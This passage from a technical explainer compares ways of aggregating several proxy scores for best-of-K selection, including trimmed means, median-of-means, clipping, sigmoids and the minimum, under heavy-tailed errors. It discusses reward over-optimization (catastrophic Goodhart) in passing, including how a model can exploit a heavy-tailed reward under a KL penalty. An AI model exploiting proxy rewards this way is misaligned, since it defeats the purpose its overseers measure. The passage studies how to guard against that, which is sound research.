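The right-hand side falls like x^(−(k+1)·alpha), so the trimmed mean has a tail index of (k + 1) · alpha. In the standing example with k = 1, two of the nine errors must exceed 7x. There are 36 pairs of errors, which gives a probability of 9 · (7x)^(−3), or one in 10,000 when x is 6.4.

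The formula counts only one of the seven scores in the average. The other six add ordinary noise, which raises the typical largest error to about 7. Leaving out this noise matters more for larger k. The formula gives 2.6 for k = 2 and 2.2 for k = 3, but the actual values are both about 4. The table uses approximate values that include the noise, rounded to whole numbers. Its last column shows how much larger the aggregate's variance is than the mean's when all nine errors are Gaussian.

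| k | Scores averaged | Tail index | Typical largest error, K = 10,000 | Typical largest error, K = 1,000,000 | Extra variance, Gaussian errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 9 | 1.5 | 141 | 3,000 | none |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 31 | 6% |
| 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 9 | 15% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 28% |
| 4 (median) | 1 | 7.5 | 4 | 7 | 49% |

Dropping one score at each end removes most of the damage at K = 10,000 and adds little variance if the errors are Gaussian. Going from k = 2 to the median adds almost no protection at that K but roughly triples the extra variance.

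Tail indices rank the aggregators correctly only when K is large enough. The median has a higher index than the trimmed mean with k = 3, but its typical largest error over 10,000 candidates is slightly larger (4.0 against 3.8). The trimmed mean does better because averaging the three middle scores reduces ordinary noise, and this benefit outweighs its lower index even in a search through a billion candidates.

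Trimming does especially well when only one proxy is bad. Suppose eight proxies have standard normal errors and a ninth has the errors of the standing example. Dropping the highest and lowest scores removes the bad proxy's extreme errors. The typical largest error is then about 1.5, compared with 1.6 for the median and 32 for the mean.

### Small panels and the choice of k

A small panel offers little choice between the trimmed mean and the median. With three or four proxies, the trimmed mean with k = 1 is the median. With five, it averages the middle three scores, and two bad proxies can move it without limit.

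| Five proxies | Typical largest error, K = 10,000 | Extra variance, Gaussian errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 171 | none |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | 11 | 14% |
| Median | 8 | 43% |

Rules of thumb from statistics don't carry over to panels this small. Oliveira and colleagues recount that Stephen Stigler compared robust averages on real data sets in 1977 and found that dropping 10 per cent of the observations at each end was often among the best choices. With nine proxies, 10 per cent rounds down to zero, so this rule would drop nothing. It is more useful to start with the number of proxies that might badly overrate the same candidate, because k must be at least that large.

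The trimmed mean is also less biased than the median when errors are skewed. In the earlier example with errors of s · (E − 1), the median of nine errors averages −0.25 · s, while the trimmed mean averages −0.13 · s with k = 1 and −0.20 · s with k = 2. Long answers have a larger s, so they are at a disadvantage of 0.4 points with k = 1, half as much as with the median.

### Guarantees for large panels

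For errors with mean zero and standard deviation sigma, Oliveira and colleagues prove a bound that assumes only finite variance. With k equal to log(4/delta), rounded up, the trimmed mean's error has a probability of at least 1 − delta of being no larger than

(12.2 + 9.7 · √(2 · log(4/delta))) · sigma / √n.

Delta enters through the square root of a logarithm, as it does with Gaussian errors. The proof fixes the k-th lowest and k-th highest scores. The scores between them then behave like independent draws from a bounded range, and averages of such draws are rarely far from their expected value.

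The bound requires n to be at least 5.83 · (2 · log(4/delta) + 2). Even a delta just below 1 takes 28 proxies, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a panel of five or nine. With 250 proxies it does apply. To be 95 per cent sure that no candidate's error exceeds the limit, delta must be 0.05/K:

| K | k | Limit for the trimmed mean | Limit for the mean, from Chebyshev's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
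| 10,000 | 14 | 4.0 sigma | 28 sigma |
| 1,000,000 | 19 | 4.5 sigma | 283 sigma |

Searching a hundred times as many candidates barely weakens the trimmed mean's guarantee, as long as k rises from 14 to 19.

An estimator must be tuned to the required confidence if the variance is known only to be finite. Lugosi and Mendelson show this with Poisson distributions, which describe counts of rare events. Suppose n independent counts add up to c. The way this total is divided among the counts has the same distribution whether each count has mean c/n or 1/n, so it doesn't help distinguish the two means. If the mean is c/n, a total of c is ordinary, so an estimator that is accurate at moderate confidence must usually return about c/n. A total of c is extremely rare if the mean is 1/n, but an estimator that is accurate at extreme confidence must usually return about 1/n even then. The same estimator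 therefore can't be accurate at both confidence levels.

A single k can work for many confidence levels if a moment of order above 2 is also finite. Oliveira and colleagues prove such a result with much better constants in the bound, but its conditions can't hold with fewer than about 1.3 million observations, so its value is in showing what is possible in principle.

They also cover infinite variance and corrupted scores. Suppose that somebody sees all n scores and replaces a share epsilon of them with arbitrary values. If k is epsilon · n rounded down plus log(4/delta) rounded up, and k is not too large relative to n, the error is at most a constant times

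M_p · epsilon^(1−1/p) + M_q · (log(4/delta)/n)^(1−1/q),

with a probability of at least 1 − delta. Here M_p is the p-th root of the average of |X|^p for the uncorrupted errors. The order p can be any number from 1 upwards, and q lies between 1 and 2. Apart from the constant, no estimator can improve on either term for all error distributions. According to Oliveira and Resende (2023), in *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression*, the corresponding bound for the median-of-means is in general strictly worse.

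With a tail index of 1.5, q must be below 1.5, so the second term shrinks roughly like n^(−1/3), no faster than the spread of the ordinary mean. The rate is this slow because the bound also covers skewed distributions, in which rare large errors all lie on one side and trimming them introduces a bias. When errors are symmetric, as in the standing example, trimming introduces no bias and its error is far smaller than the bound.

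Oliveira and colleagues illustrate this with Student t errors with 1 to 2.5 degrees of freedom. In each of 100 trials, they drew 1,000 values and dropped the six smallest and six largest to compute the trimmed mean. Rare large values strongly affected the ordinary mean when the degrees of freedom were low, while the trimmed mean stayed close to zero.

### Dropping only the highest scores

Best-of-K selection favours overestimates, which suggests dropping only the highest scores. This keeps the upper tail index at (k + 1) · alpha but leaves the lower tail index at alpha. Dropping the highest of nine scores in the standing example still leaves two or three per cent of candidates with an aggregate more than 5 points too low. Losing those few usually does little harm in a search through thousands of candidates, because other candidates of similar quality remain.

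One-sided trimming also lowers the average score. In the running example, the aggregate error averages −0.9. The reduction does no harm if it is the same for every candidate, but trimming lowers scores more for candidates on which the proxies disagree more.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, has used this method. Many such programs contain critics, networks that estimate an action's total future reward. The program prefers actions with high estimates, which are often too high, and training then uses those estimates as targets for estimates of earlier actions. TD3, which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in 2018, counters this by taking the lower of two critics' estimates. Although this operation is a minimum, it is commonly called clipping, as in *Adapting Double Q-Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

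Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, object that the minimum is coarse, because the number of critics can only change in whole steps, and wasteful, because it ignores every estimate but one. In their method, truncated quantile critics, each critic predicts 25 quantiles of the distribution of future reward instead of one average. The method pools the 125 values from five critics and drops the highest, typically about 8 per cent. It combines the remaining values with the immediate reward to form a target distribution, then trains every critic's quantiles to fit it. The program still chooses its actions using the average of all the quantiles, since the critics have already learned from trimmed targets.

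On the hardest of five simulated robot tasks, controlling a humanoid, the method earned an average of 9,540 points, compared with 7,760 for the best earlier method in the comparison. The best number of values to drop per critic was 5 for one robot, 2 for three others and 0 for the last, so trimming can't explain the gain on that last task. The method also used larger networks and more critics than the methods it was compared with.

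These values are not independent proxy scores. A high quantile may reflect luck in the environment rather than a critic's mistake, so trimming lowers the estimated value of risky actions even when the critics are right. Kuznetsov and colleagues also compared pooling the critics' values before trimming with trimming each critic separately. Pooling first can remove most of the values from one critic that is far too optimistic. Pooling first worked better for the humanoid, but trimming each critic separately seemed better for a two-legged walker.

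Later work focused on choosing how much to trim. *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the number of dropped values has to be tuned for each environment, and *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also notes this sensitivity to the environment. Tuning that number for best-of-K selection would require a sample of candidates with known true values, including some with extreme scores.

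### Winsorizing and clipping

Winsorizing replaces the k highest scores with the next highest one, and the k lowest with the next lowest, before averaging all n. The tail index is (k + 1) · alpha, as for trimming, but the highest and lowest remaining scores each count k + 1 times. With nine proxies and k = 1, the leading-order formula gives a typical largest error of 10, compared with 6.4 for trimming. Oliveira and colleagues cite experiments from 1974 that also suggest trimming is usually better.

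Clipping in the strict sense replaces any score above a preset ceiling with the ceiling, and any score below a preset floor with the floor. One of n proxies can then change the mean by at most (ceiling − floor)/n. In the first example of five proxies and three candidates, proxy 5 gave candidate A a score of 60. With a ceiling of 10, the means of A, B and C are 5.2, 6.2 and 6.0, so B, the best candidate, wins. With a ceiling of 7, the means are 4.6, 5.8 and 6.0, and C wins because the ceiling removes points that B deserved. Any ceiling between 7.5 and 15 selects B.

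Clipping scores at fixed limits removes the power-law tail completely, which trimming can't do. But such clipping is not translation equivariant, because the ceiling applies to the whole score, including the true value. If several candidates are so good that all their scores reach the ceiling, they tie.

Catoni introduced a softer method that sets no fixed limits on the scores. The ordinary mean is the number y for which the differences X_i − y add up to zero. Catoni's estimator multiplies each difference by a constant a to get z, then replaces z with log(1 + z + z²/2), or with minus the same expression in |z| if z is negative. The estimate is the y for which these new values add up to zero. A scaled difference of a million then contributes about 29 times as much to the sum as a scaled difference of 1, instead of a million times as much. Because the estimator uses only differences from y,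 it is translation equivariant.

Lugosi and Mendelson give a much tighter bound for this estimator than for the trimmed mean. With 250 proxies, the bound is 0.34 sigma at K = 10,000 and 0.40 sigma at K = 1,000,000. The bound still requires at least 26 proxies at K = 10,000, and the parameter a must depend on sigma, so one has to know sigma or an upper bound on it. Oliveira and colleagues found in simulations with Student t errors that Catoni's estimator seemed somewhat more accurate than the trimmed mean but took much more computation.

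### The sigmoid

The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns any score s into a number between 0 and 1. The result depends heavily on where the scale is centred. The table shows the mean of the sigmoid-transformed scores for each of the same three candidates.

| | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid of score minus 6 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.50 | B |
| Sigmoid of raw score | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.997 | C |

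B comes last when the sigmoid is applied to the raw scores. Most of these scores are high enough for the sigmoid to be nearly flat, so the differences between good scores almost vanish, and B's one low score, a 2 from proxy 3, outweighs everything else. A sigmoid centred too low thus behaves somewhat like the minimum. For reward models trained on comparisons, one can first subtract the score of a reference reply to the same prompt. The sigmoid then gives the Bradley–Terry probability that the candidate beats the reference.

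The sigmoid must also come before the averaging. A sigmoid applied to the mean doesn't change the ranking of the candidates, so a proxy with one huge error does as much harm as it would without the sigmoid.

The order of bounding and averaging also matters in training with a KL penalty, where the average runs over a model's outputs. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the reward for each output prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but applying a sigmoid to the average reward does not. If the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can raise its average reward enough to get close to the top of the sigmoid while hardly diverging from the original model. More reward then gains it almost nothing, so the best strategy is to reduce the divergence further, which returns the true value to that of the original model.

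### When the true value is heavy-tailed

Bounded rewards cause problems when rare, extreme outcomes are part of the goal. In Kwa and colleagues' trading example, the proper reward is profit, and clipping it removes the incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

Suppose one strategy earns 1 every day, while another earns 2 on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses 5,000 on the remaining day. The second loses about 3 a day on average. If daily profits are clipped to between −10 and 10, the second strategy appears to earn about 1.99 a day, so training would favour it.

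Clipping can be harmless when the reward is not the real goal. Kwa and colleagues mention that researchers commonly clip each change in the score to between −1 and 1 when training programs to play Atari games.

Trimming across proxies works better than clipping at fixed limits when the true values are heavy-tailed, because its cut-offs move with the scores. If nine proxies all estimate a strategy's average profit at about 5,000, their trimmed mean is also about 5,000. But if the nine scores are the profits from nine separate days, a rare loss is a correct score, and trimming discards it as it would an error.

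## When does a median of group averages help?

The median-of-means resists extreme errors far better than the mean, but only if each candidate has many scores. Tamás, Szentpéteri and Csáji (2024), in *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, trace it to work by Nemirovsky and Yudin in 1983. The steps are:

1. Choose the number of groups, g.
2. Divide the n scores at random into g groups of m scores each, so that n = g · m.
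3. Average the scores in each group.
4. Take the median of the g averages.

The median-of-means is the ordinary mean when all n proxies are in one group, and the ordinary median when each proxy is its own group. Suppose nine proxies have errors of 1, −1, 2, 60, 0, −2, 1, −2 and 1 on a candidate. Groups of three, in that order, have average errors of 0.7, 19.3 and 0. The median-of-means is off by 0.7, while the mean is off by 6.7. The error of 60 affects only one group's average, so making it larger would not change the median-of-means.

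### The proof

Suppose the errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation sigma. The average of the m errors in a group has standard deviation sigma/√m, so by Chebyshev's inequality it is off by more than 2 · sigma/√m with probability at most 1/4. We call a group bad if its average is that far off.

The median of the group averages can be off by more than 2 · sigma/√m only if at least half of the groups are bad. The groups are independent, so the number of bad ones follows a binomial distribution with an average of at most g/4. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such a count strays from its average, gives

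P(at least half of the groups are bad) ≤ e^(−g/8).

To keep this probability below delta, take g = 8 · log(1/delta), rounded up. Since m = n/g, the limit on the error becomes

sigma · √(32 · log(1/delta) / n),

which is the bound in Lugosi and Mendelson's survey. Chebyshev's inequality is weak for rare events, but here it only has to show that a group is good three times out of four. The binomial count supplies the rest of the confidence, so delta enters through its logarithm.

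### Many candidates at once

To be 95 per cent sure that no candidate's error exceeds the limit, we again set delta to 0.05/K. The table assumes 1,000 scores per candidate, with a few left over when they don't divide evenly into groups.

| K | Groups | Scores per group | Limit for the median-of-means | Limit for the mean, from Chebyshev's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61 | 16 | 0.50 sigma | 1.4 sigma |
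| 10,000 | 98 | 10 | 0.63 sigma | 14 sigma |
| 1,000,000 | 135 | 7 | 0.76 sigma | 141 sigma |

The error bound for the mean again grows like √K, but the bound for the median-of-means grows only like √(log K). With 250 scores and K = 10,000, the bound is 1.4 sigma for the median-of-means and 0.34 sigma for Catoni's estimator. These bounds come from proofs, and actual errors may rank differently.

A search over more candidates needs a larger number of groups, g. With 61 groups, the bound on the failure probability is about 0.0005 per candidate. Over 10,000 candidates, these probabilities could add up to more than 1, so the bound gives no guarantee for the search as a whole. Lugosi and Mendelson include a result by Minsker and Strawn that a single g of the order of √n works for a wide range of confidence levels if the errors also have a finite third moment. When g grows more slowly than √n,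 the variance of the median of group averages approaches π/2 times that of the mean, the same ratio as for the ordinary median with Gaussian errors.

Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025), in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, extend the argument to infinitely many candidates, such as all possible settings of a regression model. They replace the infinite set with a finite one that approximates it well enough on most groups, and the required number of groups grows with the logarithm of the finite set's size. The result holds even if the variance is infinite. However, their theorem requires at least 7,002 groups, so it shows how the required number grows but doesn't help in choosing g.

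### Infinite variance and corrupted scores

The same proof works for heavier tails once a different inequality replaces Chebyshev's. Suppose the errors have a finite moment of order p, with p above 1 and at most 2, and let M_p again be the p-th root of the average of |X|^p. With 8 · log(2/delta) groups, rounded up, Lugosi and Mendelson bound the error by

8 · M_p · (12 · log(1/delta) / n)^(1−1/p)

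with a probability of at least 1 − delta. Apart from the constants, no estimator can do better for all such distributions.

For 1,000 proxies with the errors of the standing example and K = 10,000, this bound is about 22 even with the best choice of p. It is loose here because it also covers skewed errors. With 100 groups of ten, the typical largest error is below 1, compared with 29 for the mean.

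*On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) covers the case where an adversary inspects all the scores and replaces a share epsilon of them. Each replaced score can spoil at most one group, so the median-of-means needs more than twice as many groups as replaced scores. If the variance is finite, the tampering adds an error of at most a constant times sigma · √epsilon, and no estimator can improve on that rate. The median-of-means also achieves the best possible rate when the variance is infinite.

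The median of group averages does less well with light tails. For sub-Gaussian errors, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, corrupting a fraction epsilon of the scores can add an error of order epsilon^(2/3), while the trimmed mean achieves epsilon · √(log(1/epsilon)). If 1 per cent of the scores are corrupt, these rates are 0.046 and 0.021, ignoring constants. The gap arises from skewed errors. Large groups average the skewness away, but each corrupt score then shares a group with more good scores and spoils their average. For a class of symmetric distributions that includes the Student t, de Juan and Mazuelas prove a rate of epsilon, which is the best possible.

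### Nine proxies in three groups

At 99 per cent confidence, the theorem requires 8 · log(100) groups, or 37 after rounding up. Using exact binomial probabilities instead of Hoeffding's inequality reduces this to 19, which is still more than the number of proxies in most panels. With three groups of three, the chance that at least two group averages are off by more than 1.15 sigma can be as high as 16 per cent. Chebyshev's inequality puts the chance of an error that large in the plain mean of all nine at 8 per cent at most, so grouping weakens the guarantee.

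In the standing example, the average of three errors exceeds a large x with a probability of about 3 · P(X > 3x). Two of the three groups must do so, and there are three pairs of groups, so

P(median-of-means error > x) ≈ 3 · (3 · P(X > 3x))² = 0.25 · x^(−3).

The tail index is 3, and solving for one in 10,000 gives a typical largest error of about 14.

| Nine proxies | Typical largest error, K = 10,000 | Typical largest error, K = 1,000,000 | Extra variance, Gaussian errors |
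|---|---|---|---|
| Median-of-means, three groups | 14 | 63 | 35% |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | 7 | 31 | 6% |
| Median | 4 | 7 | 49% |

With nine proxies, trimming one score at each end gives the same tail index as a median-of-means over three groups of three, with half the error and much less extra variance. Two huge errors can defeat either aggregator, but the trimmed mean removes one and divides the other by seven, while the median-of-means divides each by only three. The median-of-means is unaffected if both errors land in the same group, which happens in a quarter of random splits. There are 280 ways to form the groups, so the winner of a search may depend on an arbitrary split.

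A single bad proxy does little damage to a median of group averages. When eight proxies have standard normal errors and a ninth has the errors of the standing example, the typical largest error is about 1.8, slightly worse than the 1.5 for the trimmed mean and 1.6 for the median.

Grouping does help with skewed errors, even in a panel of nine. When each error is s · (E − 1), as before, the median-of-means has an average error of −0.06 · s, compared with −0.13 · s for the trimmed mean with k = 1 and −0.25 · s for the median. Averaging the errors in groups of three removes much of the skewness that biases the median. In the earlier example of short and long answers, the long ones lose 0.18 points under the median-of-means and about 0.8 under the median.

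*RoPoLL* (2026), a paper on panels of language-model judges, also advises against the median-of-means for small panels. It argues that the method suits heavy-tailed data, whereas the danger in a panel is a minority of corrupt judges. It recommends the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' score lists. When each judge gives only one score, this is the ordinary median.

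### Many scores for one candidate

A median of group averages suits cases where many scores are easy to collect, such as when hundreds of people rate the same output, one AI judge scores the same answer many times at random settings, or a policy's reward varies over thousands of episodes. Repeated scores from one judge converge on that judge's average score, so grouping them can't remove the judge's bias.

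Collecting ten scores in each of 98 groups for 10,000 candidates takes 9.8 million scores. Fewer are needed if a first round screens the candidates with a few scores each and a second collects fresh scores for only the best 20, which requires 48 groups per finalist at 95 per cent confidence. The finalists need fresh scores because the first round selected them partly for their lucky errors.

Groups also need to be large enough that most of them contain the rare events that affect the average. The earlier trading strategy earns 2 on most days but loses 5,000 on one day in 1,000. If each group has 100 days, about 90 per cent of the groups contain no loss, and the median of their averages is 2. If each group has 1,000 days, most contain at least one loss, and with many groups the median is about −3, the true average.

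*Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to records of past episodes. The method divides the episodes into groups, estimates the long-term value of each action separately from each group, and takes the median. With heavy-tailed rewards, the median was 1.5 to 30 times more accurate than the same estimation methods without grouping. When the approach was used to learn new policies from standard datasets, scores were about 1.3 to 3 times higher. The spread of the group estimates also shows how uncertain a value is. A low quantile of them can serve as a cautious estimate, which helps to prevent a rarely tried action from being chosen because its value was overestimated by chance.

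The proof for the median of group averages assumes independent scores from one distribution, which successive episodes may not provide. *Nonasymptotic Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation in Smooth Banach Spaces* (Whitehouse, Chugg and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative that makes a rough first estimate, clips later scores to within a fixed distance of it, and averages the clipped scores. This method achieves similar rates and requires only that each score has the same expected value given the earlier ones, but the user must know a bound on a moment of the errors.

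### Bandits with heavy-tailed rewards

In a bandit problem, a program chooses one of K options, called arms, in each of T rounds and receives a random reward. Trying an arm to learn about it uses a round that might have gone to a better arm. The program's regret is the average reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm. A common strategy estimates each arm's average reward, adds a margin for uncertainty, and picks the arm with the highest total.

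Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, replaced the mean in this strategy with the median-of-means and other robust estimates. Because the program can go wrong in any round, they set delta to 1/t² in round t, so an arm with enough observations has 148 groups by round 10,000. If the variance is finite, regret grows only like log T, the same order as with light-tailed rewards. Earlier work with the plain mean had only proved bounds that grow like a power of T.

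The constants in the regret bound are large. For two arms whose average rewards differ by 0.5, with a variance of 1, the bound is roughly 768 · log T. This exceeds the regret of choosing the worse arm every time until about round 15,000. Setting the method's margin also requires a known bound on a moment of the rewards.

Tamás and colleagues remove that requirement when rewards are symmetric around their average. They test a guess at the average by repeatedly flipping the signs of randomly chosen deviations from the guess and recomputing the median-of-means. If the original estimate lies below nearly all the recomputed ones, the guess is too high. The highest guess that passes the test replaces the estimate plus margin.

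They simulated two arms with power-law rewards and a tail index of 1.15, and averaged the regret over 100 runs. Their method had the lowest regret whether the arms' averages differed by 0.1 or by 0.5. The standard median-of-means strategy has a better guarantee than the plain mean, but when the difference was 0.1 the two did about equally well over the length of the simulation, even though they gave median-of-means the exact moment of the rewards.

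Researchers later extended robust estimates to bandits in which an arm's average reward depends linearly on its features. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists methods that use the median-of-means, truncation and, in 2025, a form of Huber's regression that processes each observation once.

Genalti and Metelli (2026), in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, determine how much regret increases when nothing is known about the tails, a question they had posed as an open problem in 2025. Their algorithm tries all the arms for a while and then commits to one, using the median-of-means to estimate rewards. With K arms and T rounds, if the variance is finite but has no known bound, the worst-case regret grows like K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), up to logarithms, instead of the √(K · T) possible with a known bound. For two arms and a million rounds, that is about 12,600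 instead of 1,400, before constants. The extra regret comes from exploration, because an arm with low rewards so far may still produce a rare, enormous one. Their algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T for any fixed moment order above 1, but they prove that no algorithm can guarantee this uniformly over all such orders.

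## When does taking the lowest score help, and when does it hurt?

The minimum protects a search against overestimates better than the other aggregators do, but one underestimate is enough to make the search reject a good candidate. The median, the trimmed mean and the median-of-means protect equally against overestimates and underestimates.

### Overestimates

The minimum of nine scores is more than x too high only if all nine proxies overrate the candidate by more than x. If their errors are independent,

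P(minimum error > x) = P(X > x)^n,

which falls like x^(−n·alpha) under a power law. In the standing example the upper tail index is 9 · 1.5 = 13.5. Solving 10,000 · (0.5 · x^(−1.5))^9 = 1 gives a typical largest error of about 1.2, compared with 4.0 for the median and 141 for the mean. An index of n · alpha is the upper limit for all five aggregators.

The minimum suits best-of-K selection, which favours candidates with high aggregate errors. One faulty proxy can put a bad candidate on top under the mean, whereas all nine must overrate it under the minimum. The minimum also works well when the proxies vary in quality. It never exceeds any of the scores, so its upper tail is no heavier than that of the lightest-tailed proxy, even if the errors are not independent. If eight proxies have standard normal errors and the ninth has the errors of the standing example, the typical largest error is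 0.4 for the minimum, 1.6 for the median and 32 for the mean.

These figures make the minimum look better than it is, because it is usually too low to begin with. In the standing example, its error is below −3.6 for half of the candidates. A shift that is the same for every candidate doesn't affect the ranking, so the distance from a typical error to the largest one matters more. That distance is 4.8 for the minimum and 4.0 for the median. With nine standard normal errors, the distance is 1.8 for the minimum, 1.5 for the median and 1.2 for the mean. The minimum's variance is then more than three times the mean's.

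The minimum still has a power-law tail, with index 13.5, so Kwa and colleagues' theorem on catastrophic Goodhart applies to it too. *Only Segmented Heavy Tails Can Produce a Light-Tailed Minimum* (Foss, Scheutzow and Tarasenko, 2026) examines when taking a minimum can remove a heavy tail altogether. It uses the cumulative hazard, −log P(X > x), because the hazards of independent errors add when one takes their minimum. A light tail needs a cumulative hazard that grows at least in proportion to x, but a power law's grows only like log x, and the sum of nine such hazards still grows too slowly.

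Two heavy-tailed errors can have a light-tailed minimum only if each has a "segmented" tail. The hazard rate at x must stay above a fixed multiple of x over ever longer ranges, so that one tail drops steeply wherever the other is flat. Power-law and lognormal tails are never segmented.

### Underestimates

The minimum is more than x too low if any proxy underrates the candidate by more than x. For independent errors,

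P(minimum error < −x) = 1 − (1 − P(X < −x))^n ≈ n · P(X < −x)

when x is large. The lower tail index stays at alpha, and large underestimates become n times as likely as with one proxy. The mean has the same lower tail index, but dividing by n makes its large underestimates much rarer.

| Standing example | Chance that a candidate loses more than 10 points |
|---|---|
| One proxy | 1.6% |
| Mean of nine | 0.5% |
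| Median of nine | one in 8 million |
| Minimum of nine | 13% |

A larger panel makes the problem worse. With 20 proxies, 27 per cent of candidates lose more than 10 points under the minimum.

### The effect on the winner

Underestimating a candidate can change the result of a search only by making another candidate win instead. Heavy lower tails alone therefore don't cause a catastrophic Goodhart effect. If overestimates are light-tailed or absent and a fixed share of candidates is not underestimated, the best of those candidates keeps improving as K grows.

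Numerical integration gives the winner's average true value in the standing example, again with standard normal true values:

| K | Best candidate | Winner by median | Winner by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| 100,000,000 | 5.7 | 0.6 | 4.5 |

The minimum does worse than the median up to K = 10,000 and much better at a million. All nine errors are positive for one candidate in 512, or about 20 in 10,000. These candidates have a minimum error of at least +1, while all the others have a minimum error of −1 or lower, so about 95 per cent of the winners come from these 20. The best true value among 20 candidates averages only 1.9.

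Among a million candidates, nearly 2,000 have nine positive errors, and the best of these has a true value of about 3.4 on average. With this many candidates, those with the highest medians rank there mostly because of errors. The true value of the candidate with the highest minimum keeps rising until K is beyond a trillion. It is low at small K partly because no error in this example is smaller than 1 in size. If most errors were close to zero, fewer good candidates would be ruled out.

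### Many good candidates or only one

Suppose each proxy has a 10 per cent chance of grossly underrating a candidate, whatever the candidate's quality. Nine proxies all avoid this with probability 0.9^9, so 39 per cent of candidates are untouched. The share depends on the size of the panel:

| Proxies | Candidates without a gross underestimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 9 | 39% |
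| 20 | 12% |

The median of nine becomes far too low only if five proxies fail together, so it spares 99.9 per cent of candidates.

How much the loss matters depends on how many good candidates there are. If true values are standard normal, losing 61 per cent of 10,000 candidates lowers the best remaining true value only from about 3.9 to 3.6. If ten candidates are equally good, at least one survives 99 per cent of the time. But if only one of the 10,000 solves the problem, the minimum of nine proxies discards it 61 per cent of the time.

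Hsu and colleagues find a similar trade-off for cautious selection with a single reward model. In their analysis, caution hurts most when high-scoring replies are extremely rare, because a cautious rule is then unlikely to pick one.

The minimum also lowers the scores of some kinds of candidates more than others. With nine Gaussian errors of standard deviation s, the minimum score averages 1.49 · s below the true value. If s is 1 for conventional answers and 3 for unusual ones, an unusual answer has to be about 3 points better than a conventional one to get the same score on average. This helps if the proxies disagree about unusual answers because those answers are dangerous, but hurts if they disagree because the answers are original.

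### Estimating an average reward

A heavy lower tail does more harm to an estimate of a policy's average reward than to best-of-K selection. A policy is a rule for choosing actions or writing outputs. Zhu and colleagues treat estimating a policy's value and choosing a policy as separate tasks, and the minimum behaves differently in each. A score of −1,000 has the same effect as any other losing score in best-of-K selection, but it lowers an average in proportion to its size.

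In the standing example, the minimum error averages −7.4, so a policy's average minimum score is 7.4 points below its true average. The minimum error also has infinite variance, which makes estimates of that average unstable. Among 100 outputs, the lowest minimum error is typically about −59, which alone lowers the average by about 0.6. If two policies have the same error distribution, the bias cancels when they are compared, but the random variation remains. If alpha is 1 or below, the minimum score has no finite mean.

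Reinforcement learning also relies on averages, since each training step uses the rewards of a batch of outputs. A single extreme underestimate can therefore dominate a step. Clipping the scores at a floor before taking the minimum limits this effect. In best-of-K selection, clipping doesn't change the winner as long as the winner's minimum is above the floor. But it can't get a good candidate selected when one proxy has underrated it, because the candidate's minimum is still low.

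### When a low score is a warning

So far, every low score has been a mistake. If a low score reflects a real defect, the minimum keeps information that the median discards. Summary D in the earlier example cited a source that doesn't exist, and only proxy 5 detected this. D had a higher median than summary E, but D's minimum is 1 and E's is 6, so taking the minimum selects E.

Suppose one candidate in ten has a hidden defect, and each of nine proxies has a 20 per cent chance of noticing it and giving a very low score. Each proxy also has a 1 per cent chance of giving a sound candidate a very low score by mistake. If the proxies act independently, the aggregate scores are very low for these shares of candidates:

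| | Defective candidates | Sound candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 87% | 9% |
| Second-lowest score | 56% | 0.3% |
| Median | 2% | practically 0% |

Of the candidates that the minimum keeps, 1.6 per cent have a defect, compared with 10 per cent of all candidates. If false alarms were ten times as common, the minimum would discard 61 per cent of the sound candidates. Whether the minimum helps therefore depends on how often a lone low score is correct, which people can check by examining a sample of candidates that have one.

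Even when the proxies raise few false alarms, a large search can find defects that every proxy misses. All nine proxies miss the defect in about 134 of every 1,000 defective candidates. If the defect also makes a candidate look more impressive, one of those 134 may win.

*Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) gives a possible example of low scores serving as useful warnings. Its planner uses an ensemble of models to predict how well a plan will work. In one test, a simulated walking task where failure ends the episode, one version of the planner used the median prediction to update plans and the maximum to evaluate them. It favoured plans with a high prediction from at least one model, and these plans failed when the models were slightly wrong. A version that used the minimum for updates and the median for evaluation performed much better. Because both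 rules changed at once, some of the gain may come from dropping the maximum.

Developers also commonly take the minimum when they want a cautious reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several language models directly on preference data. Each model implies a reward for a response, based on how much more likely it makes the response than the original model does. The method subtracts each model's average implied reward for the prompt, so that the rewards share a common zero, and then takes the lowest reward.

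When the proxies measure different requirements, a low score on one may reflect a real failure. In the earlier example with five parts of a goal, candidate G scored 0 for safety and cost, and the minimum correctly favours F. If each part has several proxies, we can take the median within each part and then the minimum across parts. With three parts and three proxies per part, the error in the combined score has an upper tail index of 9 and a lower tail index of 3 in the standing example. The typical largest error is about 2.5, and 0.2 per cent of candidates lose more than 10 points.

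### Subtracting the standard deviation

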